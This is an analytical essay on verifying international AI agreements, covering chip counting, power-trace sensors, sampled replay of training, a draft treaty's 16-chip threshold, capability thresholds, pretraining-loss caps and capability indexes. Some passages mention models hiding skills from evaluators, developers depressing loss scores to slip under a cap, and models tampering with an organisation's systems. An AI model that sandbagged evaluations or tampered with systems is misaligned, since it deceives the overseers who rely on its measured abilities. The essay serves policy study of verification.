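Suppose a company runs a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, and its government declares that no training run there exceeded 10^26 FLOP last year. Chemical reactors often hold traces of what people made in them, but chips keep no trace of finished jobs, so inspectors must either collect evidence while the chips are working or rely on the company's records.

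*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the task into parts. For this declaration, inspectors would have to confirm that the work the company reported is genuine, that its known data centres did no other work, and that no large data centre is missing from the list. The weakest of these checks limits the whole system, because anyone trying to cheat would target it.

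### The size of a hidden run

If each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or 2.9 million chip-days. That is about 290 days for 10,000 chips and 29 days for the 100,000 chips at this site.

The site has 36.5 million chip-days in a year, so the forbidden run would use 8% of its capacity. The company would have to disguise that 8% as something else, such as answering customers' questions or idle time. If inspectors can account for 95% of the chip-days, the remaining 5% is too little for the run. But the company could spread the run over two years, so inspectors would have to carry their accounts over from one year to the next.

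This is the mass balance of a chemical inspection with chip-days in place of tonnes, and it too works less well at bigger sites.

### What a chip count can prove

An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can work out the most computing it could have done. The safe assumption is that the chips always ran at top speed, which is about 2×10^15 operations a second for an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic. A site with 5,000 H100s that opened 100 days ago could have done at most 8.6×10^25 operations. It cannot have broken the limit by itself, and the inspector can tell this without learning anything about its work.

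Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start on this immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. The equipment is ordinary, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates a software version of this as a near-term option. The method works only as long as nobody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip.

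The 100,000-chip site has enough capacity for a dozen forbidden runs a year, so inspectors cannot rule one out by counting chips. They need to know what the chips were doing.

### What electricity reveals

The site's electricity meter shows whether the chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or serving customers. A sensor on each chip can reveal more, because different kinds of work draw current in different patterns.

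The newest test of this idea is *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 24 November 2026). Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and ordinary use. A program learned what the permitted work looked like and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

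Those are excellent results for a single chip running a small model. At the same false-alarm rate, 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, though that rate is uncertain because it is based on only one alarm. A monitor for a data centre could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that change their behaviour together, as they would in a large training run, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

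The program also needs a trustworthy recording of the permitted work to learn from. When Kimpson gave it flawed recordings, it sometimes raised alarms almost constantly and sometimes failed to detect training, with no sign that anything was wrong. The silent failures are much worse for inspectors. Inspectors can catch some of them by running known training on the chip to see whether the alarm goes off.

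### Records of what ran

Cloud companies rent out chips and already record, for billing, how many each customer uses and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that these companies report each customer's total computing to the US export-control agency twice a year. The total is one chip's peak speed multiplied by the share of that speed in use, the seconds of activity and the number of chips. Companies would also have to pool their figures, because a customer could split one job among several of them.

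A declaration of rented computing could be checked against the customer's copy of the bill, just as a chemical plant's sales can be checked against its customers' invoices. But there is no bill when a company trains its own models on its own chips, as happens in many of the largest training runs.

Network traffic is harder to fake. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model's weights, whereas a chip answering a customer sends only a little text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not train together efficiently. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code.

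The difference between training and ordinary use is shrinking, however. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear whether this method can keep pace with frontier training. Reinforcement learning narrows the difference further, because the model spends much of its training time writing answers, as it does for customers.

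Inspectors could instead record the traffic in and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway device that would capture this traffic for later checking. To keep the contents private, the device can give inspectors only a short string computed from the data, called a cryptographic commitment. The string reveals nothing useful about the data but would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. If a dispute arises, the company produces the data and inspectors check that it yields the same string.

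The chips themselves could keep such records. Some already have "confidential computing" features, which cloud customers use to keep their data secret from the machine's owner. These features can also certify what software is running. Ansari notes that the versions reviewed did not work for jobs spread over several chips, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

### Repeating a sample of the work

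A commitment proves that nobody changed a record afterwards, but the company could have written a false record to begin with. The strongest way to detect a false record is to repeat some of the computation it describes.

During a declared training run, the company saves the model's weights at intervals and keeps the code and data used between saves. Inspectors pick one interval at random, load the weights from its start, run the same code on the same data and compare the result with the weights saved at its end. If they match, the company very probably did that part of the training. Chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the company and the inspectors need to agree beforehand on how close the match has to be.

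Random sampling makes it practical to check the log by repeating jobs. Suppose the company disguised the forbidden run as other jobs, making 8% of the log entries false, and that repeating a false entry always exposes it. Each randomly chosen entry has a 92% chance of missing the fraud. The chance that 37 such entries all miss it is 0.92^37, or less than 5%.

Repeating the work also exposes almost everything the company wants to hide, including its code, training data and weights. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), proposed a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. Each side could run agreed tests on the other's material there without seeing it. No such data centre exists, and Scher and Thiergart call computing equipment that rival governments both trust "a tall order".

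### How long it would take to get ready

The RAND paper groups the possible checks into six layers: features inside the chips, recorders on the network, physical sensors combined with repeated work, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies. It finds that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance alone. But the first three, which are technical, could probably be evaded until researchers solve a long list of problems.

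The verification layers that rely on people are the closest to ready. A secret training run on 10,000 chips needs engineers, electricians and managers, and any of them might reveal it. How well this works depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are, and outsiders can hardly estimate either.

The table combines the readiness ratings in Ansari's review with the other proposals described above.

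| Check | What it shows | What it exposes | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, seals, cameras, visits | The most computing the site could have done | Number and layout of chips | Yes |
| Satellite images and site electricity | That a large data centre exists and is busy | Little | Yes, for large sites |
| Current sensor on each chip | Whether the work resembles what the company declared | Timing and type of work | Tested on one chip |
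| Billing and allocation records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Customers and their spending | Yes, at cloud companies |
| Network recorder | What data entered and left the cluster | Little if it releases only commitments | Design only |
| Records from the chips | What software ran | Little if the chip's security holds | In part |
| Repeating a sample | Whether entries in the log are genuine | Code, data and weights, unless a neutral site protects them | No |
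| Whistleblowers and interviews | Plans and hidden projects | Whatever the staff know | Yes |

Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. For this estimate, they assumed, pessimistically, that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss. They thought devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work, while new features inside chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to design new chips and then wait for them to replace the old ones.

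Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty needs most are among the least developed, including a meter inside the chip that counts its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By that estimate, if chipmakers began now, the features would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

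Such estimates deserve some caution. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of guard processor in less than two years. This device sits beside an existing chip and monitors its activity. Seventeen months later, in April 2026, Ansari still classed the idea as needing research. The estimate may have been sound, since their report assumed strong political backing, but a government planning a treaty should not count on the device being ready.

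Few of these proposals include a cost estimate. Ansari reports that one of them, the network of servers for locating chips, would cost less than $1 million over several years. A neutral data centre, or sensors on millions of chips, would presumably cost far more.

### Data centres that nobody declared

Even perfect checks at declared sites would miss any training a company did elsewhere. Chemical inspectors also face this problem, as they did in Syria, but AI inspectors would have some advantages.

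The main advantage for inspectors is that few companies can make AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. No important chemical precursor has so few suppliers. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, at least until more countries learn to make their own. China already makes some.

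Chips are also easier to account for than precursors because computing doesn't use them up. A chemical plant can explain a missing precursor by saying it was made into pesticide, but an inspector who counted 5,000 chips last year should find 5,000 this year, or records showing where the missing ones went.

The difficulty is accounting for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources, located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it traced 15.7 million to an owner. The rest are not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and governments could demand sales records that it could not see. Still, even 1% of the total, about 200,000 chips, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two weeks.

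A hidden chip, unlike a stolen tonne of precursor, can be reused for forbidden work. Chips go out of date within several years, so a secret stock loses much of its value if inspectors track every new chip. But better training methods let old chips achieve more.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. That is just about good enough for a limit of 10^26 operations, because a site with 10,000 chips would need most of a year to reach it and a smaller one would need longer. This leaves time for someone to notice the deliveries or for an employee to disclose the work.

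### Why one draft treaty starts at 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law and somewhat less than the training compute of leading open models in 2025. It would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, because anyone can download many of them.

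A developer could train a new model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only after reporting all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, though the United States or China could veto them. People could keep using existing models.

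The draft would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored site. One of its reasons for this figure is that 16 chips need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so people with unmonitored chips could do small runs but would find a forbidden one impractical. These times assume fast 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. At a slower 4×10^14 operations a second per chip, 16 chips perform about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year and need five years to reach 10^24.

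Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would exceed the threshold by accident. MIRI doubts that inspectors could find much smaller groups of chips. Its timetable allows one day to register sites with more than 10,000 chips, ten days for those above 1,000, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. It does not expect authorities ever to register every chip.

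The 16-chip threshold works only if small groups of chips stay separate. A hundred groups of 16 chips, working together without any loss of speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days. The draft forbids owners from linking such groups, and it would also restrict research on training methods that work over slow connections. If those methods improve anyway, the threshold will protect much less than the calculation for a single group suggests.

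### What happens when the limit falls tenfold

If a regulator lowers the training limit tenfold, nearly every part of checking a declaration becomes ten times harder. The table again assumes 4×10^14 operations a second per chip. The last two columns are for the declared site with 100,000 chips.

| Training limit | Chips that can reach it in a year | Share of the site's yearly capacity | Samples for a 95% chance of exposure |
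|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 8% | 37 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 0.8% | 380 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 0.08% | 3,800 |

Secretly exceeding a limit of 10^26 operations would take a building that satellites have a fair chance of finding, but 79 chips are enough to exceed 10^24. MIRI compares the power draw of one H100 chip to that of an average American home, so the smaller site would use about as much electricity as 79 homes, as do thousands of ordinary workshops and offices.

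Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites fails first as the limit drops. They expect monitoring at declared sites to hold up much better, because inspectors would watch each chip individually. That is true of a good sensor or meter on every chip, but not of methods that check totals or samples, which are closer to being ready. An electricity meter or billing record is unlikely to account for 99.92% of a large site's work. The RAND paper covers only activities that use thousands of chips for months, partly because smaller violations would be hard to tell from statistical noise.

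The MIRI draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors can easily check that chips are off. Chemical inspectors rarely need anything so drastic at a working plant. Switching off a data centre that serves hospitals and banks would be very expensive, and governments would be tempted to accept weaker evidence instead.

The 16-chip threshold would also have to keep falling as training becomes more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI assumes, it would fall to about five chips after one year and about two after two years. The draft therefore bans research that would make training much more efficient. Inspectors would have to enforce that ban mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, since a researcher may need very few chips to test a new idea.

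## What a capability threshold lists, and in what units

A limit on chips or training compute has to fall whenever training becomes more efficient, but a capability threshold can stay the same because it directly describes something harmful that a model might be able to do. Its disadvantage is that nobody can test a model until it exists.

Capability thresholds also differ from benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. A score of 80% on a set of virology questions is only one piece of evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to help a beginner make a virus.

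A judgement of risk is broader still, because it covers safeguards, users and past behaviour as well as ability. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents involving its models. Such a rating can rise without any model becoming more capable, and it can fall because the company has improved its monitoring.

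### Thresholds in words

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish capability thresholds and revise them often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates two of the company's thresholds, for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The table paraphrases thresholds from the three companies' 2025 frameworks, plus Anthropic's newer one for AI research, with the companies' own words in quotation marks. Later revisions may have changed details of the 2025 thresholds.

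| Company and subject | What the model must be able to do | What an assessor could measure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons (2025) | "Significantly" help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, weapons of mass destruction | Education of the people helped | "Significantly" |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry (2025) | Give "novice" actors "meaningful" help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Success with the model and with 2021 tools | "Novice", "meaningful" |
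| Google DeepMind, weapons (2025) | Give actors with low to medium resources "uplift" that adds expected harm at a "severe" scale | The actors' budget | "Uplift", "severe", the harm to expect |
| OpenAI, cyberattack (2025) | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the finding and use of valuable flaws | Whether a person had to step in | "Reasonably hardened", which flaws are valuable |
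| Google DeepMind, cyberattack (2025) | Give enough "uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a "severe" scale | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| OpenAI, AI research (2025) | Help as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Researchers' output, roughly | What such an engineer would add |
| Google DeepMind, AI research (2025) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Cost | Whether the work is as good |
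| Anthropic, AI research (2026) | Double the pace at which AI capabilities improve | The factor of two, given a measure of pace | Which measure to use, and how much of the gain AI caused |

"Uplift" means how much more harm someone could do with the model than without it. Testers can measure some of it by experiment. Suppose they set 100 biology graduates a laboratory task and let half of them use the model. Thirty of the 50 with the model succeed, compared with 20 of the 50 without it.

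That difference is barely statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. Anthropic uses "significantly" to mean that the help is large enough to matter, and two honest, careful assessors could disagree about whether this model meets that threshold. One might point out that the model raised the success rate by half. The other might reply that 40% of the graduates managed without it, and that the task left out the hardest steps of making a weapon. They would agree about a model that helped nobody, or one that helped everybody succeed at every step.

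In November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a published account of how it tested the model, that it did not consider the model to have met its AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two statements are compatible because the system card was about one model, while the filing rested on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

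Companies may be wise to act before a model crosses a capability threshold, but a treaty could hardly base duties on what a company expects of its next model. Inspectors can at least try to examine a model that exists. A company's private expectations are much harder to check, and it could avoid new duties by lowering its forecast.

The criteria for chemical schedules, with their "would", "could" and "might", are just as vague as capability thresholds. But governments have to interpret those words only once for each chemical, when they decide whether to list it. An inspector who finds sarin does not have to consider how useful it would be in a war. A capability threshold has to be interpreted again for each new model, often by the developer alone.

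Governments could copy the chemical arrangement by choosing a set of tests and a pass mark in advance. They would argue mostly over which tests to choose, and assessors would then only have to run them. The tests would have to be reliable, which is a separate problem, and governments would need a scale for the pass mark, as they have with kilograms for chemicals.

### Pretraining loss as a unit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that developers should use pretraining loss, or the equivalent measure perplexity, as a scale for comparing their models and setting shared safety standards.

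To measure loss, testers run the model on a text it was not trained on and record the probability *p* that it assigns to each token from the tokens before it. The loss for one token is −ln *p*, which is 0.11 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 90% and 0.69 if it gave it 50%. The model's loss is the average over the whole text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

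Pachocki trusts this number because he sees most AI methods as ways to use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict (or equivalently compress) a huge amount of data. If new abilities come mainly from better prediction, then loss tracks general ability, whoever or whatever did the research.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but wrote that he doesn't know what they will be.

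OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he did not propose a figure for the first limit or a date for it to begin.

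Loss has an advantage over training compute as a threshold measure because it measures part of what training produces rather than what goes into it. A loss limit of 0.80 marks the same level of text prediction however little compute a model took to train. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a personal comment making much the same point from an employee of METR, a research group that tests advanced models.

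Any limit in Pachocki's range could matter soon. METR's analysis of the figures, by Cotra and Denain, covers 13 OpenAI models, which the company tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

### Kaplan's reply

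Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December with his company's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit was that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates the figures he used to show this. The last column gives scores on Anthropic's general ability index, which combines many tests.

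| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on the index but have almost the same loss, apparently because they are the same model underneath. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's improvements came from post-training alone. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than any of these models but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

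If OpenAI and its rivals had agreed in 2023, soon after GPT-4, not to build models with a loss below 0.90, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A limit on loss alone is a bit like weighing a precursor without checking whether anyone has run the final reaction.

Pachocki had already conceded part of this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems he named: progress can happen outside pretraining, laboratories are difficult to compare, loss is remote from any test a regulator could act on, and the floor of loss is unknown. Loss has a floor because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much ability lies in the last few hundredths above it.

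In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much the omission matters, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on a public index of ability from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. The margin of error on that share runs from 35% to 75%.

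If the leading closed models behave like these, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is not sure they do. The estimate also comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would move money and staff into post-training, so progress at a fixed loss would probably speed up.

Kaplan thinks that shift could itself be dangerous, because reinforcement learning may be harder to do safely than pretraining. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build something smarter without breaking the cap.

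### Whose text, and whose tokens?

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so their results aren't directly comparable. A lower loss may only mean that the sample was easier to predict. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's caution that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

Average loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and each company has its own. Two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company's tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's average loss is 0.90. If the other's cuts it into 1,200, its model's average is 0.75, and that model seems to have passed nearly all of OpenAI's published progress since GPT-4. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic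 uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive common limit would bind Anthropic first.

Testers can easily fix this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was not hard. Comparisons within OpenAI's own series may need it too, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published curve does not correct for the change.

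Choosing the text takes more work, though Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make a shared test set fairly easily. The text would have to be new or secret, because a model that has already seen a passage predicts it too well. Ivanov used only text written after the training data for all his models had been collected. His main result hardly changed when he compared code, web pages and miscellaneous text. This is somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's curve, which the philosopher Toby Ord suspects is partly an artefact of newer models being trained more heavily on code. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its sample was small.

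Two assessors who test the same model with a sealed text and an agreed formula should get nearly the same figure. The companies' written thresholds are all far less reproducible. However, this test would require the model as it was before post-training, and some proof that the company built its product from that model.

### What a limit does to the measure

Developers usually want test scores to overstate what their models can do. If a capability limit were measured by loss, they would want the scores to understate their models' abilities, and they could easily make a model do worse on the test.

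Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z. The model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but a developer might find subtler ones, such as training on material that spoils the model's predictions in ways that later training can undo. Auditors could respond by reading the training code and data, and by training the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

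In some cases nobody could tell whether a developer was cheating. A company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill gaps in the middle of a text. The model's ordinary loss would then be a weaker measure of its ability, whatever the company's motives.

A cap would also let unused progress build up, because researchers would keep discovering better training methods while their employers could not fully apply them. If someone stole the methods, or the developers dropped the agreement, the delayed progress could arrive all at once. Larsen and colleagues note that nearly every way of slowing AI has this drawback, and they would like to limit research on pretraining methods as well. A delay followed by a jump still leaves more time for safety work than no delay, and they favour the cap even as Pachocki stated it, provided that a reasonable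 third party judges compliance.

That seems right for a voluntary agreement among companies that want it to succeed. Rival governments negotiating a treaty have to assume that somebody will try the subtler tricks, so auditors need to read the code and data, which are among the things companies least want to show.

### One number from many tests

Kaplan would rather track several things: general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He uses a combined index for general ability. The best-known public index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It drew on nearly 40 tests at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

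*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an unknown ability *C*. Each test has an unknown difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which is high if a small gain in ability makes a large difference to the score. The expected score is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

and a computer looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that come closest to all the real scores at once.

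Suppose a hypothetical test has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 should score 27% on it, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 73%. If a second test has a difficulty of 160 and the same slope, a model that scores 27% on it has an ability of about 150, the same as a model that scores 73% on the first. Two models that took different tests can therefore be placed on the same scale, as long as enough other models took both tests.

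The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

The strongest argument for an index is that it can outlast its individual tests. A test becomes useless once every good model gets nearly full marks, but adding harder tests to the index extends the scale. An index also reflects the effects of reinforcement learning, which loss omits. And it is harder to cherry-pick 40 tests than one, especially when outsiders run some of them.

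Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so an old model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has changed or retested the model. If a legal threshold were set on this scale, a model that was legal in January could be over the limit in June. Governments could freeze the calculation, but the frozen version would soon lack tests hard enough to measure new models.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the limit were 155, an assessor could not tell whether the model had exceeded it.

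A more serious weakness is that the index measures breadth, while treaty negotiators would mostly worry about particular abilities. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. A model that could only design viruses would fall well below any general limit. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cyberattack, and the cyberattack index is closer to what a capability threshold is meant to measure. Nothing as well developed exists for biological weapons, where nobody wants to publish the most informative tests.

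The choice of tests affects even the broad trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four measures and found no acceleration in one of them, an index built from coding problems that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Anthropic's index began as a copy of Epoch AI's method, but most of its hundreds of tests are internal. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The score of 149 for o3 is therefore Anthropic's own figure, and outsiders cannot recalculate it.

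Units with an everyday meaning have these problems too. METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. By contrast, a tenfold increase in the weight of a precursor always means ten times as much of the chemical, whatever the starting amount.

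Scores also cannot be meaningfully added the way tonnages can. If three models each score 140, the total of 420 does not measure anything. A national ceiling like the one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals therefore has no obvious equivalent.

### When the two scales disagree

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, but neither of the combined indexes, Epoch AI's and METR's, broke from its trend in the same way. METR's index appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

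On 5 December METR suggested that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis. Loss depends on predicting one token at a time, whereas most tests let a model write long stretches of reasoning before it answers. If the newest models are much better at single predictions but have gained less from writing at length, their loss would drop sharply while their test results kept rising at the old rate.

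If METR is right, both measures are accurate but measure different things. The spring of 2026 would have counted as an emergency under a treaty that used loss, but as nothing unusual under one that used an index.

A regulator could use both measures and require a declaration when a model crosses either threshold. If the thresholds were a loss of 0.89 and an index score of 140, GPT-4.5 would qualify on loss, o1 and o3 would qualify on index score, and GPT-4o would not qualify. A developer would have to manipulate two quite different measurements to keep a model off the list. Inspectors could use the declarations to decide which models to examine, but they would still have to find out whether any of those models could help someone make a nerve agent.

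## Whether an inspector could confirm or rule out a capability

Finding sarin in a sample proves that it was there, and watching a model break into a network proves that the model can do it. Negative results are more informative in chemistry. A laboratory can add a known trace of sarin to a clean sample and check that its instrument detects it, so it knows how small an amount it would have missed. When a model fails a test, the evaluator knows only that it did not show the capability on that test.

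Evaluators can partly imitate the laboratory's check by training a model to hide a skill they know it has, then seeing whether their usual methods recover it. But a skill hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than one nobody has noticed.

### What 30 failures prove

Suppose an inspector gives a model 30 attempts at a hacking task and it fails every time. A model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time, because 0.9^30 is 0.042. At the usual 95% confidence, 30 failures therefore rule out only success rates above roughly 10%.

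A 10% success rate is enough for an attacker, because the chance of at least one success in 44 attempts is 1 − 0.9^44, or 99%.

The inspector can make more attempts. If *n* attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*. It takes 299 failures to bring this limit down to 1% and almost 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. Even then, if the true rate is at that upper limit, an attacker who makes about one and a half times as many attempts as the inspector has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

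How much this matters depends on the task. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, so dozens of failures may cost little more than the computing time. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to learn that one attempt failed, and would probably run out of money long before the 44th attempt.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and use the same prompts, tools and time limits. The 10% limit therefore holds only for the elicitation the inspector used. This is a bigger problem than the number of attempts, because better elicitation can turn a model that nearly always fails into one that nearly always succeeds.

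### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026) also stresses in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score depended on a special set-up.

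The foundation had seen an even larger difference with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model saves. The adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one.

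With the standard harness, the result also depended on how much reasoning the testers asked for. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort. If a treaty had set its pass mark at 80%, this model would have fallen well below or well above it, depending on the testers' choice of software. The testers also could not have told from their spending that the lower score was an underestimate. The 38.6% result cost about $48,000 and the 99.9% result about $19,000, because a model that plays well needs fewer moves.

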